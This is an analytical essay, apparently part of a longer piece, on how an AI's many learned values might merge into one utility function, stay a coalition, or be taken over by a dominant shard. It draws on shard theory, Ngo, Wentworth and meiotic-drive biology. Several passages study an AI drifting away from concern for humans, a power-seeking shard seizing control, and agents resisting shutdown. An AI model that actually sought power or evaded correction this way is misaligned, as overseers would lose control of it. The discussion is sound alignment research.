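The idea of a values handshake originally concerned separate AIs. The LessWrong entry *Value handshakes* quotes the writer Scott Alexander's example of an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and an alien AI that wants thumbtacks. War would be wasteful, and both can estimate their chances of winning. If the paperclip AI's chance is 60%, they could instead rewrite themselves as one AI that aims for a mixture of 60% paperclips and 40% thumbtacks. Merging has an advantage over dividing the universe between them, because the merged AI can use each resource for whichever product it suits best.

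Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared such AIs to two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and act without knowing what the other side knows. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that the people in the company serve its owners. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs much better than companies, since two AIs could create a third to pursue their combined goals.

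A weight of 0.6 doesn't amount to a 60% share, though. If both products cost the same and the merged AI maximized 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks, it would make nothing but paperclips. It would produce Alexander's mixture if each extra item mattered less than the one before, in the right way. For example, if $p$ and $t$ are the shares of resources that go to paperclips and thumbtacks, maximizing

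$$0.6 \ln p + 0.4 \ln t$$

leads to exactly 60% and 40%. So a value with a substantial weight may still end up with nothing, depending on how the utility functions curve. In the dogs-and-diamonds example the limited choice of options prevents this.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* argues that compromises inevitably reflect the parties' power and not our ideas of fairness. For shards, the closest equivalent to the odds of victory is what each would get without an agreement, (3, 3) in the example. That leaves a wide range of possible deals. Suppose the agent always takes (4, 2) in B, but takes (2, 4) in only a quarter of the A's, so that it averages 6.75 dogs and 3 diamonds. The dog-shard then gets all the gain, while the diamond-shard is no worse off than without an agreement. The argument from mutual benefit doesn't favour (6, 6) over this deal.

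In Turner's story, the subshards that pursued diamonds most aggressively received the most reinforcement in training, so they dominate the final utility function. This is plausible, but it means that a shard's weight can depend on how often the situations that activate it happened to come up in training.

The weights also mean little until the utilities have a common scale. If we multiply a shard's utilities by ten, they represent the same preferences, but the shard now counts for ten times as much in the sum. We could adjust each utility function to a standard range before adding them up, but there is more than one reasonable way to do so. The problem is easy to miss with dogs and diamonds because we can count them. Friendship and knowledge have no such units, so someone weighing them would have to decide how much one is worth relative to the other before any formula could help.

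### What the shards can foresee

Dai worried that the shards, which need not be very intelligent, might mistakenly settle on a bad utility function. Turner's safeguard is that shards bid based on predicted results. Suppose maximizing a proposed function would fill half the universe with tiny dog-like shapes and half with tiny diamond-like ones. An agent that cares about dogs and diamonds in the ordinary way would not want that, so if it foresaw the result, its shards would bid against adopting the function. Turner expects them to accept only functions that mostly favor what the agent would already consider sensible.

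On this view, a utility function is a rule of thumb the agent makes for its own use, to avoid waste. The agent would put most effort into working out what to do in situations it expects to meet, and little into bizarre ones. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* quotes a comment in which Turner calls utility a measuring stick that helps keep shards from wasting resources, but adds that this doesn't give a person one utility function for all contexts. This is a much weaker claim than the ending of the diamond story, where the AI does acquire one utility function for all contexts.

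Dai asked why the agent would stop at a rule of thumb when an explicit utility function that fully represented both values would ensure that they never undercut each other again, even in unforeseen situations. A utility function would also make it easier for the agent to merge with others. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* suggests that AIs may cooperate far more easily than people do by combining their utility functions. To Dai, a goal-directed optimizer seemed the only known design that comes close to being reflectively stable, which means that the agent would keep it after thinking it over. Dai allowed that other designs might turn up and did not consider this outcome inevitable.

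The two positions differ mainly over situations that the agent can't foresee. Dai's guarantee is valuable because it covers these situations. Turner's safeguard doesn't cover them, since no shard can bid against a result that the world model fails to predict. A cautious agent might therefore prefer to leave some conflicts unresolved until it meets them. How close it comes to having a single utility function would depend on whether it loses more from those conflicts or from committing too early. Dai also pointed out that competition might force AIs to become more like optimizers before they are ready. In that case the shards could merge even if they would have done better to wait.

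### Whether the agent can change itself

An agreement is of little use if the agent can't keep it. When situation A recurs, the dog-shard is active and (3, 0) still offers more dogs than (2, 4). The diamond AI can deal with this because it can access its own weights. Turner imagines it limiting how strongly a shard can activate, testing changes on a copy, and restoring an earlier version of itself if its values begin to drift.

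People have weaker tools, such as making resolutions, avoiding certain places or asking a friend to check on them, and these often fail. A person may also keep to a bargain because breaking it today would make it harder to trust their own plans tomorrow, but this arrangement would be closer to a coalition than to a merger.

Even with full access to its weights, an AI might be unable to separate its values from the rest of what it has learned. A candy-shard, as Turner describes it elsewhere, may consist of thousands of small influences, such as salivating at the word "candy" when hungry, and need not contain any number that could go into a sum. The agent would have to construct a utility function to represent the shard, then check that the function favoured the right things. In debates about separate AIs, one reply is that AIs with separable goals would outcompete the others because they could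 merge. Different ways of organizing a single mind do not compete in this way unless the agent or its developers try several and keep the best.

### Soares's objection and Turner's reply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, criticized the diamond story soon after Turner published it. He doubted that training would produce a clean diamond-shard. The AI might instead come to care about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds, along with many values related to thinking efficiently. Even if the AI did acquire a diamond-shard, Soares saw no reason why reflection should lead it to maximize diamonds in particular.

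Soares argued that the result of reflection is very sensitive to how an agent resolves its conflicts. Most people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care about distant people as much as those in front of them, or might instead decide that their reluctance to kill face to face was a mere reaction and that they should care no more about people in front of them than about distant ones. The stronger feeling also doesn't necessarily prevail. People may greatly enjoy mocking their opponents and feel only faint unease about it, yet the unease may be what survives reflection.

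Turner replied that the AI considers the consequences of a new utility function before adopting it. If it makes decisions mainly based on whether they lead to more diamonds, it will reject a function that leads to none. Turner accepted that reflection seems sensitive in some ways, and that the subject needs more serious work, such as a mathematical theory of coalitions among values. But Turner thought a shard's frequent influence was some evidence that it would last, provided the shard is also active across many situations and during reflection.

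Turner also distinguished competition for resources from direct opposition between values. A shard for making diamonds and a shard for making staples compete only for energy and materials, and one comet may suit diamonds while another suits staples. Enjoyment of mocking opponents directly opposes kindness, so there is much less to trade, and the other shards may well remove that enjoyment. The handshake is therefore most likely among values that compete only for resources.

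Soares and Turner were partly arguing about different goals. Soares's institute had posed the problem of building an AI that reliably maximizes one simple thing. Turner thought that goal was mistaken, and wanted only an AI that would make many diamonds among other things. Turner's reply works quite well for that aim if the diamond-shard is strong and active when the AI rewrites itself. It doesn't answer the bomb example, because there the person has to decide what the value covers. A concern for others that is active only face to face can't influence that decision while the person is thinking in the abstract.

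### One formula with many values

If the handshake succeeds, the diamond AI's many values remain as terms in its one utility function, and removing any term with a real weight would change some of its choices. The agent is unified only in the sense that it trades those values off at consistent rates. Turner's argument is therefore compatible with many values surviving.

Genes reach a different kind of unity without an agreement. *Social justice, genomic justice and the veil of ignorance* (Okasha, 2012) compares fair meiosis with another of Harsanyi's arguments, in which an impartial observer ranks societies without knowing which member they will be. The observer has an equal chance of being anyone, and so prefers the society with the highest average utility. An allele in a fair meiosis is in a similar position.

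Okasha considers an organism with one copy each of alleles $A$ and $a$. If meiosis could be unfair, $A$ would do better from two successful gametes, one of which carried it, than from three that all carried $a$, although the organism would leave more offspring in the second case. Under fair meiosis, the expected number of copies of each allele is one from two gametes and one and a half from three. A larger total number of successful gametes is then better for both alleles and for the organism, so their interests align without negotiation.

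Nobody has to choose the weights either. The alleles count equally because each has the same chance of being passed on, and we can compare fitness directly between genes because it is a number of copies.

Fair meiosis gives the alleles a common interest, whereas a handshake leaves the values as different as they were and sets an exchange rate between them. At a weight of 0.5, the merged agent would give up two dogs for three diamonds, or two diamonds for three dogs. Someone who offered it both trades could tell that it still valued both dogs and diamonds.

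## Takeover by one shard and absorption into a simpler value

An agent can also end up with one goal without any bargain among its values. One shard may gain control of what the agent does, or the agent may come to see its old values as instances of a simpler one. Either way, the original values are preserved less fully than after a handshake, where each value gets a term in the formula.

### How one shard could gain control

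A shard can gain control just by being useful in many places. Suppose training covers ten kinds of situation equally often, and a shard's bid rises by 0.01 whenever the shard contributes to a reward. A shard for gaining power contributes in nine of the ten, and a friendship-shard in one of those nine. If their bids start equal, after 500 rewards the power-shard's has risen by 4.5 and the friendship-shard's by 0.5. When the two later favour different plans and the agent chooses as in the earlier toy model, it picks the power-shard's plan about 98% of the time, even though the two never conflicted during training.

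This assumes that strength gained in chess or trading carries over to decisions about friends. A network might instead learn a separate strength for each kind of situation, in which case the friendship-shard could remain competitive in decisions about friends.

Power is the usual example because it helps with almost any task. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* lists knowledge, power and resources among the goals an AI could acquire because they correlate with reward in training.

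*Value drift threat models* (2023) suggests that a very few shards, such as the urge to avoid death, may have much more influence than the many small ones, such as the urge to eat cake. The small ones could disappear if an AI repeatedly redesigned itself or built successors. Each version might understand "caring about humans" a little differently, and once the AI is powerful enough, nothing outside it would reliably correct the drift. A drive to gain power or build tools is more durable because the environment keeps rewarding it. If each redesign had a 90% chance of preserving concern for humans and a 99% chance of preserving the drive for power, their chances of surviving 20 redesigns would be about 12% and 82%. The AI might notice the change and call it moral progress, as people do with the change in attitudes to slavery.

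Self-modification also allows a much faster takeover, which Turner called an internal coup. A shard that is dominant for an hour could bid for a change that makes it permanently dominant.

### What the other shards could do about it

The other shards' best defence is to influence the agent's plans early. David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) gives the example of someone who has an offer from a top law school and dislikes their own egotistical streak. The high pay at a big law firm would serve most of their other goals. But they foresee that law school would repeatedly reward their egotism, so they turn the offer down while their other values can still prevent it from taking over. Udell thinks people avoid heroin for the same reason. They know how rewarding it would be, but also that the resulting shard would harm everything else they care about.

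A shard that is itself trying to gain control can use the same method. If it can influence long-term plans, it can keep the agent away from situations that activate a rival, so the rival gets no reinforcement. For example, someone's concern for their health might lead them to avoid the street with the sweet shop until the craving fades. A simple craving can't influence long-term plans, so Udell expects the more agent-like shards to bypass the simpler ones. However, avoidance may leave the rival intact. Udell describes people who carefully stay away from bars and then drink heavily once they are in one.

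An AI that could edit its own weights would have stronger defences against a takeover, including backups. But after one shard took over, the AI might no longer want to restore the backup. It would therefore need something like an automatic rule, set up in advance, that restores the old version whenever certain signs of changed values appear.

Shard theory is compatible with takeover, since a summary of the theory includes the seizure of power by agent-like shards among its claims. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* notes this, but also raises the doubt that if one shard takes over, the theory might describe only an early stage of an agent's development. It is unclear, though, whether one shard or several would seize power, and several capable shards might still have to bargain with one another.

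The losing values might not last long. In the discussion of *Value systematization*, one reader pointed out that if other values always outvote a value, the agent can delete that value without changing its choices and save the effort of considering it.

### A driving allele after it has won

The genetic counterpart of takeover is a driving allele that reaches fixation. Every individual then has two copies, so every gamete carries the driver and there is no rival left to exclude. López Hernández, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the evolution of Schizosaccharomyces pombe populations with multiple killer meiotic drivers*, study a family of drivers in fission yeast called *wtf* genes. Each makes a poison that reaches all the spores (the yeast's equivalent of gametes) and an antidote that protects only the spores that inherit the gene. If a share $x$ of the population has the driver,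 and the poison kills a fraction $t$ of the unprotected spores, the share of all spores that die is

$$t\,x(1-x).$$

With $t = 1$, 25% of the spores die when half the population has the driver, 9% die when 90% has it, and none die when the whole population has it.

The organisms may still be worse off than before the driver appeared, because it may do harm besides the killing. Madgwick and Wolf (2021), in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, model a poison that also reduces the fertility of the individual that makes it. If the driver enters 90% of the gametes of individuals with one copy, and one copy lowers fertility by 15% and two copies by 30%, the driver spreads to fixation. It then loses its transmission advantage, but every individual is now 30% less fertile.

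Even then, the conflict can start again if a mutant version of the driver makes the antidote without the poison. The driver has no advantage over this mutant, and an individual with one copy of each loses only 15% of its fertility. The mutant therefore multiplies by 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21, each generation while it is rare.

A fixed driver may also decay. De Carvalho, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *The wtf meiotic driver gene family has unexpectedly persisted*, explain that it no longer gains anything by driving, so mutations that disable it can accumulate. If the driver is on a sex chromosome or does severe harm, fixation can instead wipe out the host population and the driver with it. Mutation can also make a driver's poison harm its own carriers. Nidamangala Srinivasa, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Functional constraints of wtf killer meiotic drivers*, engineered *wtf* genes whose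 antidotes do not effectively neutralize their own poisons, and suggest that similar genes may cause occasional infertility in wild yeast.

The *wtf* family has nevertheless lasted for more than 100 million years. De Carvalho and colleagues suspect that it survives by continually producing new drivers. In the models of López Hernández and colleagues, an exact duplicate of a driver stops spreading once the original is fixed, but a duplicate that has evolved a different poison and antidote can usually spread to fixation too. So after fixation ends the contest at one place in the genome, another can begin elsewhere.

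A takeover by a shard could be broader and more lasting than the fixation of a driver. A fixed driver has replaced its rivals at only one locus, and the rest of the genome carries on building the organism, but a dominant shard could affect every decision the agent makes. The shard also would not necessarily decay once it had no rivals, because a shard for gaining power still brings the agent power when nothing opposes it. Fixation is more final in one respect, because it eliminates the driver's rivals from the population, whereas a shard that lost out to the dominant one may still be in the network and could regain influence in new situations, unless the agent or further training removes it.

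A completed takeover would also be hard to detect. *Identification of novel genes responsible for a pollen killer*, a study of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, notes that a killer has no effect in populations where the antidote is fixed. This may be why biologists have mostly found such killers in plants by crossing species or subspecies. For a neural network, the nearest equivalent to such a cross might be comparing its choices with those of a copy saved earlier in training.

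### Several rules become one principle

In absorption, an agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, so none of the old values has to defeat the others. Ngo calls this value systematization. He compares it to progress in science, such as the discovery that Newton's mechanics is a special case of general relativity. The new value has to balance simplicity against conservatism about the old ones, much as a scientific theory has to balance simplicity against fit with the data.

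Suppose a woman has several rules about helping people. She visits friends who are ill, helps neighbours who ask, keeps her promises and tells the truth. One evening, when she has promised to visit a friend in hospital, a neighbour asks her to drive a sick child to a clinic. Her rules support both trips but don't rank them. She could decide on an order for each pair of rules, but four rules make six pairs and ten make 45, and the right order may depend on how much is at stake. Then she realises that all her rules tend to make people's lives go better. If she cares about welfare itself, she can choose the drive simply by judging that it will do more good than the visit. Caring about welfare also gives her a reason to help strangers abroad, whom her rules hardly covered.

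Most of her behaviour stays the same, because visits, favours and honesty usually increase welfare. But suppose a friend gives a bad speech at a wedding and asks her how it went. The principle favours lying, because a lie would add 3 units of welfare by sparing his feelings and subtract 1 unit through the risk that he finds out.

In a values handshake, her values might instead have agreed on a weighted sum in which telling the truth was worth 5 units of welfare in itself. She would then tell her friend the truth, and would lie only when a lie did more than 5 units of good. After absorption, she values honesty only when it is useful. Ngo gives a similar example of someone who strongly values honesty, becomes a utilitarian and starts lying whenever it helps. A trained AI may begin with some good values and lose them in this way, so he is sceptical when people cite shards as a reason to think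 that AI is very unlikely to be dangerous.

A value that doesn't fit the new principle may disappear. Ngo points out that if an agent absorbs all its values but one into a single principle, the leftover value accounts for much of the remaining complexity, so a pressure towards simplicity may remove it. Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. For example, an AI might start by valuing resources in general, then train only in settings where money is the sole resource, and end up valuing just money.

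### Why a mind might simplify its values

Ngo sees several pressures towards simplicity in AI. Neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and developers use methods that strengthen this tendency because it helps the networks generalize. If developers reward an AI for describing its intentions accurately before it acts, it may come to favour intentions that are quick to explain. Other pressures work against simplicity. For instance, training changes a network in small steps, and developers may want a model whose values don't shift suddenly. Ngo expects AIs to put less weight on simplicity than people do, because brains are more limited in size and in the data they learn from.

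Systematization could still lead to the same result as a takeover by a power-shard. An AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to see all three as instances of gaining power over the world. One reader thought AIs would more likely seek power as a means to other ends, as political movements do. Ngo replied that an AI's final goals will probably relate to what its training rewarded, which is likely to include curiosity and gathering resources.

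Another reader argued that an agent has no reason to replace its values. If it values X, Y and Z for their own sake, and W is a simple principle that generates all three, then W is at most a convenient shortcut, and the agent should keep checking that W still leads to X, Y and Z. It would switch to W only if it also valued simplicity enough to override the other values combined. This desire would need some limit, since the simplest set of values is none at all. The reader thought people adopt broader values by mistake. Someone who cares about Alice and Bob finds it easier to aim at helping people in general when thinking about politics, and eventually forgets that this was a shortcut.

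Ngo answered that the old values are often too vague to keep unchanged. People may have no procedure for choosing between conflicting rules, or may be unsure what counts as lying. He expects very capable minds to have ways of noticing and correcting the parts of their thinking that don't make sense. The reader had imagined an agent that wants a particular gear in a machine to keep turning. Ngo asked what would happen if the gear repaired itself by replacing its atoms, making it unclear what counted as the same gear. It might then be simpler to value whichever gear drives the piston. The reader thought such an agent would be discovering what it had valued all along.

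Ngo's reply seems to answer only part of the objection. It gives an agent a reason to settle cases that its values leave open, such as the choice between the hospital and the clinic. But the woman's honesty had a clear implication for the wedding speech. To explain why her honesty gives way there, Ngo has to rely on a preference for simplicity, which he assumes is strong in most agents. He calls simplicity and conservatism "meta-values". He and the reader therefore agree that something like a drive for simplicity has to outweigh the old values, and disagree mainly about how strong it is.

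An agent could also settle open cases without adopting a single principle. A third reader suggested that people can add an exception whenever two rules conflict, much as chess players learn finer rules with more exceptions as they improve. Someone else objected that chess players already have one overriding goal, to win.

It is also uncertain how completely people absorb their values into a simpler one. One commenter doubted that many self-described strict utilitarians have only one value. The commenter thought a somewhat confused verbal part of them was fighting other parts and sometimes suppressing them. If that is right, the woman may feel uneasy about lying to her friend because she still values honesty for its own sake. Her concern for welfare would then have outweighed her honesty without absorbing it.

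### Why genes do not systematize

Genetics has no counterpart to systematization. Ngo mentions evolutionary theory as an example of systematized beliefs, because it explained most animal behaviour as the result of traits that increase fitness. But the theory simplified biologists' beliefs and left the animals' genomes unchanged. A genome has no representation of what its genes are for, so several genes that serve one purpose can't be replaced by the purpose itself. A gene may decay because another gene has the same function, but the surviving gene is not a more general version of both. Evidence about how often absorption happens therefore has to come from people and trained networks.

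## The argument that values can stay a coalition

Compromise, takeover and absorption can each leave an agent with a single utility function. Ngo expects a preference for simplicity to push agents toward one, but he has also worked on a theory of agents that never develop one. In 2025 he proposed thinking of an agent as a coalition of subagents, each made up of smaller subagents, that cooperate and compete while keeping their own goals. He calls this coalitional agency and describes the work so far as vague and tentative.

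### Cake for Alice and Bob

Ngo's main example is a merger between two people. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and an extra cake is worth the same to them however many they already have. They want to become one agent that maximizes expected utility, so by Harsanyi's theorem its utility function must be a weighted average of theirs. The agent therefore gives every cake to whichever of them has the higher weight. At equal weights it doesn't care who gets the cakes, so even the smallest bribe could decide who does.

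Alice and Bob might also want the agent to value fairness between them, but no weighted average of their utilities can express this. For example, in one coin toss, heads gives both of them a cake and tails gives neither of them one. In another, the winner gets a cake and the loser gets nothing. Each person expects half a cake from either toss, so a weighted average scores the tosses equally. An agent that cared about equal shares would prefer the first.

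The merged agent also cannot settle the matter by preferring to toss a coin for the cake, because an expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a lottery to all of its possible results. This follows from the independence axiom, one of four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected-utility maximization. *On The Independence Axiom* describes the other three as relatively uncontroversial. Independence requires that an agent's preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. Suppose the agent is indifferent between cake for Alice and cake for Bob. Mixing each with an even chance of cake for Bob turns the first into the coin toss and leaves the second as cake for Bob for certain, so the agent must be indifferent between those too.

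Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of agency, rejects this axiom in *geometric rationality is not vnm rational*. He thinks a rational agent can strictly prefer a lottery to every sure outcome. One rule that allows this is to maximize the product of the parties' expected gains. Suppose two people want a cake that can't be cut. Giving it to either person scores 1 × 0 = 0, while a fair coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But if Alice wins the toss and the agent applies the rule again, another toss still scores 0.25 and giving her the cake still scores 0, so the agent would keep tossing forever unless it treated the first result as binding.

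One reader of Ngo's proposal thought the cake example was less of a problem than it looks. Suppose Alice and Bob have 12 units of money between them. One person's cakes will cost 1 unit each and the other's 2, and each person is equally likely to have the cheaper ones. If they split the money, each gets either 6 cakes or 3, and so expects 4.5. A merged agent that weighted them equally would spend all the money on the cheaper cakes, so each person would get either 12 cakes or none, and expect 6. Both therefore gain in expectation when they agree to merge, even though one will end up with nothing. And if each extra cake mattered less than the one before, the merged agent would maximize the weighted sum by dividing the cakes between them, as happened with paperclips and thumbtacks when logarithms were used.

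Ngo accepts this, but thinks the deal fails once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Whoever learns that they will get no cake has a strong reason to back out. Both parties also have reasons to lie beforehand. If Alice persuades Bob that her cakes will usually be the expensive ones, he may agree to give her a weight of 0.7 to make up for it. A unit of money spent on her then scores at least 0.35, and a unit spent on Bob scores at most 0.3, so she gets every cake whatever the prices are. Outsiders can also exploit the merger. A friend of Alice's could offer the agent cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, and the agent would then spend money that was once Bob's on feeding her.

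### Agreeing on a procedure

Ngo would have the parties agree on a procedure for making decisions while keeping their separate goals. Ideally each party would do best by following the procedure honestly, a property that economists call incentive compatibility. His model is the method for sharing a cake in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Similarly, one member of the couple who share a car could divide next year's Saturdays into two groups, and the other could choose which group to control. The one who divides has good reason to make the groups equally attractive, and neither has to know how much the other likes swimming or what each town will offer by next summer.

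For more complicated agents, Ngo suggests using prediction markets to combine the subagents' beliefs, auctions to choose plans and votes to settle values. In the auction, a subagent pays for the right to carry out its plan and receives the reward that the plan brings, so it would lose by bidding more than it expects to earn. (In Pope and Turner's account, shards pay nothing for their bids, so nothing similar discourages overbidding.) For the votes, he favours a method in which each option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each, and each values its own favourite option at 10 and the other's at 0. If both vote for their favourites, each can expect 5. If a compromise is worth 7 to each, both gain by agreeing to vote for it. However, Ngo notes that subagents can benefit under this method by starting from extreme positions.

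A second reader objected that two AIs would never settle for a wasteful merger. They would keep looking for a better one until no improvement was possible, and the result would nearly always be an expected-utility maximizer. Ngo replied with the example of a marriage. If the spouses decide separately about different matters, some of their decisions will clash. They could avoid this by putting one spouse in charge, who promises to give weight to the other's wishes, but the other couldn't enforce that promise. Ngo thinks people and countries accept some waste because they don't want to depend on such promises.

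In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo applies the idea to an AI's goals. An agent can't keep all its goals fixed as it learns, because some of the concepts in them will turn out to be mistaken. A medieval believer whose highest aim was to reach heaven would have to drop or adapt that aim after concluding that there was no heaven. Ngo assumes that goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and try to survive, and that the agent's desire to systematize its goals has to bargain with them. He also assumes that outside incentives affect the bargaining without dominating it. On these assumptions, a simple value could keep its influence long after the others had become more sophisticated, because it secured its place early.

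Ngo acknowledges that the first assumption is speculative, and it is less plausible for smaller subagents. A juice-shard that works like a thermostat couldn't secure anything for itself. If the shards' common planner bargained for it, the planner would need some reason to protect it.

### Whether the members would choose a leader

Another critic argued that a coalition of subagents is unstable, because the subagents could choose one of themselves at random and let it rule. Each would have a fair chance, and the agent would become an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Ngo replied that a random leader is very far from the best the subagents could do. In the earlier example of dogs and diamonds, a random leader gives each shard an expected 4.5 of what it values (the average of 7 and 2), compared with 6 under the compromise and 3 without an agreement. If the shards can't trust each other to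 keep a compromise, and can somehow make a leader permanent, choosing one at random is a reasonable second choice.

The same critic doubted that we can learn much about capable agents from coalitions. Simple chess programs pursue a goal quite well without any subagents. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small specialised animals, but it looks and behaves so much like one jellyfish that we can usually ignore its parts. The critic expected the subagents of a highly optimized AI to become parts of a single machine in the same way.

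Ngo agreed that a perfect planner would not need a coalition, but he expects even strongly superhuman agents to be far from perfect, and so to benefit from a subagent that can object to a plan on grounds the planner doesn't use. For example, an investment may look flawless in a spreadsheet, while an adviser who has seen many similar schemes expects it to fail. This is a good argument for keeping several sources of judgement, but a weaker one for keeping several sets of values, since the adviser can want the same things as the planner. The critic later began to doubt that the standard theory of rational belief is complete, but still wasn't convinced that coalitions were the right replacement.

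### Committees in which every member has a veto

*Why Subagents?*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a different argument for pluralism. It starts from the common claim that an agent must either maximize some utility function or waste resources. Wentworth describes an agent that keeps a pepperoni pizza when offered a mushroom one, and keeps a mushroom pizza when offered pepperoni. An indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as swapping was free. Wentworth's agent instead has incomplete preferences, which means it ranks some pairs of options in neither direction.

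A committee can have incomplete preferences even if each member's preferences are complete. Suppose one member cares only about pepperoni and another only about mushrooms, and the committee accepts a swap only if neither member loses by it. It will trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both, but it will never trade pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse.

Nobody can trick this committee into a sure loss. The usual trick works on an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such an agent will pay for a series of swaps that ends with the pizza it started with. But the committee accepts a swap only if it leaves every member at least as well off, so no series of swaps can leave it with the same pizza and less money. Wentworth also points out that if there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no such cycle, some committee of this kind can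 represent them.

Wentworth had in mind systems whose choices depend on their history. In a financial market, for example, how wealth is spread among traders affects what the market as a whole will buy, and traders won't spontaneously give their wealth to one another. He suggested that people are similar, and that a complete scan of someone's brain would be more likely to reveal several negotiating optimizers than a single optimizer.

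Unanimity is an odd requirement for shards, though, since a weak craving usually can't block a plan. One commenter suggested counting only the subagents strong enough to stop the decision at hand. When people fail to do what they have resolved to do, their stronger motives seem to override the weaker ones rather than reach agreement with them.

### What the committee gives up

Wentworth later changed his mind after Nate Soares persuaded him that such a committee can miss sure gains, even though it is safe from sure losses. Wentworth and David Lorell set out the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They took up the question because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AIs that don't resist shutdown. If capable agents tend to complete their preferences, that safeguard might not last.

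Suppose a committee will face one of two situations, each with a probability of one half. In the first, it has an option worth (1, 0) to its two members, and someone offers to replace it with (0, 3). In the second, it has (0, 1) and the offer is (3, 0). One member loses in each case and vetoes the change, so the committee expects

$$\tfrac12(1,0) + \tfrac12(0,1) = (0.5,\ 0.5).$$

If the members agree beforehand to accept both offers, they expect

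$$\tfrac12(0,3) + \tfrac12(3,0) = (1.5,\ 1.5).$$

Both members gain by signing the agreement. Afterwards the committee behaves as if it ranked (0, 3) above (1, 0) and (3, 0) above (0, 1), which is how an agent that weights both equally would rank them.

A simple exchange of vetoes won't always benefit both sides, but Wentworth and Lorell show that randomizing can solve this. In their example they share a pizza. Wentworth values pepperoni at 3, mushroom at 2 and anchovy at 1, while Lorell values anchovy at 3, pepperoni at 2 and mushroom at 1. Suppose that over a year they can switch from mushroom to anchovy on 10 evenings, which Wentworth would veto, and from anchovy to pepperoni on 40, which Lorell would veto. If both gave up their vetoes, Wentworth would gain 70 points and Lorell would lose 20. They can instead agree that Wentworth gives up his veto and Lorell gives up his with a probability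 of one quarter. They then make the first switch on 10 evenings and the second on an average of 10. On balance, pepperoni replaces mushroom on an average of 10 evenings, and each man expects to gain 10 points.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences are stable only when the members can gain nothing by completing them further, and that a utility function can represent such preferences. They present this as an intuitive argument, not a general proof, and list several weaknesses. The members consider the future when they choose contracts, but then judge each offer as if no others would follow. They may also disagree about which offers are likely. In the example with two situations, suppose the first member thinks the first situation has a 90% chance and the second member thinks it has a 40% chance. The first member will sign only if the committee is more than three times as likely to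 accept the second offer as the first offer, while the second member will sign only if it is less than twice as likely. No such contract suits both, although they could try to bet on their disagreement.

An agent could also avoid the waste without completing its preferences. Defenders of incomplete preferences argue that it can compare whole plans at the start and rule out any that is worse for every member than another plan. In the example, this rules out refusing both offers, because accepting both is better for every member. But the committee still has no ranking among accepting both, which gives (1.5, 1.5) in expectation, accepting only the first, which gives (0, 2), and accepting only the second, which gives (2, 0). It can carry out any of these three plans without waste, and no fixed weights have to determine the choice. This seems a sound reply to the claim that avoiding waste requires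 a complete ranking. However, it shows only that such an agent is possible, and the agent's behaviour under any one plan may look just like a maximizer's.

Markets provide some practical evidence, since most economists deny that a market as a whole behaves like one agent with a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell answer that somebody could then make money by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. That might be true, but the contracts may be missing because they would cost more to arrange than they would bring in.

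### When every member of a coalition gains

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Ngo, Su Hyeong Lee and Risi Kondor ask when joining a coalition benefits every member. Each member $i$ is again a probability distribution $P_i$ that values outcomes by their log probabilities. The coalition combines its members by logarithmic pooling,

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i},$$

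where the weights $\beta_i$ add up to one and $Z$ makes the probabilities do so too. A member gains if

$$\sum_o P(o)\log P_i(o) > \sum_o P_i(o)\log P_i(o).$$

The left side is the value it expects when the coalition's distribution determines the outcome, and the right side is the value it expects when its own distribution does.

With only two outcomes, the pool's probability for each outcome lies between the members' probabilities. If one member gives an outcome a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.9, an equal pool gives it about 0.79, which is better for the first member and worse for the second. If the members favour opposite outcomes, the pool is worse for both.

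With three outcomes, both values can gain. Suppose the options for an evening are dinner with friends, chess or a film. One value assigns them probabilities of 0.899, 0.1 and 0.001, and another assigns 0.899, 0.001 and 0.1. Logarithmic pooling with equal weights gives about 0.978, 0.011 and 0.011, so dinner, which each value favors most, becomes more likely than under either value alone. Each value's expected score rises from −0.333 to −0.204, whereas an ordinary average of the two distributions would have lowered it to −0.561. Logarithmic pooling works better here because a value that gives an outcome a very low probability can sharply lower that outcome's pooled probability, which is a softer form of the committee's veto.

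The example therefore involves little real conflict. Lee, Kondor and Ngo also prove that some groups can't benefit all their members under any positive weights. For instance, if one value assigns the three outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other assigns 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, both lose by joining, whatever the weights. The gains also depend on assuming that a value in sole control would pick outcomes at random from its own distribution. If it always picked its favourite, it would get dinner every time and score −0.106, which is better than it does in the pool. A value that could take over and plan well would then have no reason to join.

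Two more proven results bear on how stable a coalition is. First, if every member strictly gains in a coalition, slightly different overall behaviour also has a decomposition in which every member gains, so a small change need not make mutual benefit impossible. Second, a member's gain need not extend to its parts, since we could split a value that benefits from the coalition into two smaller values, one of which does worse.

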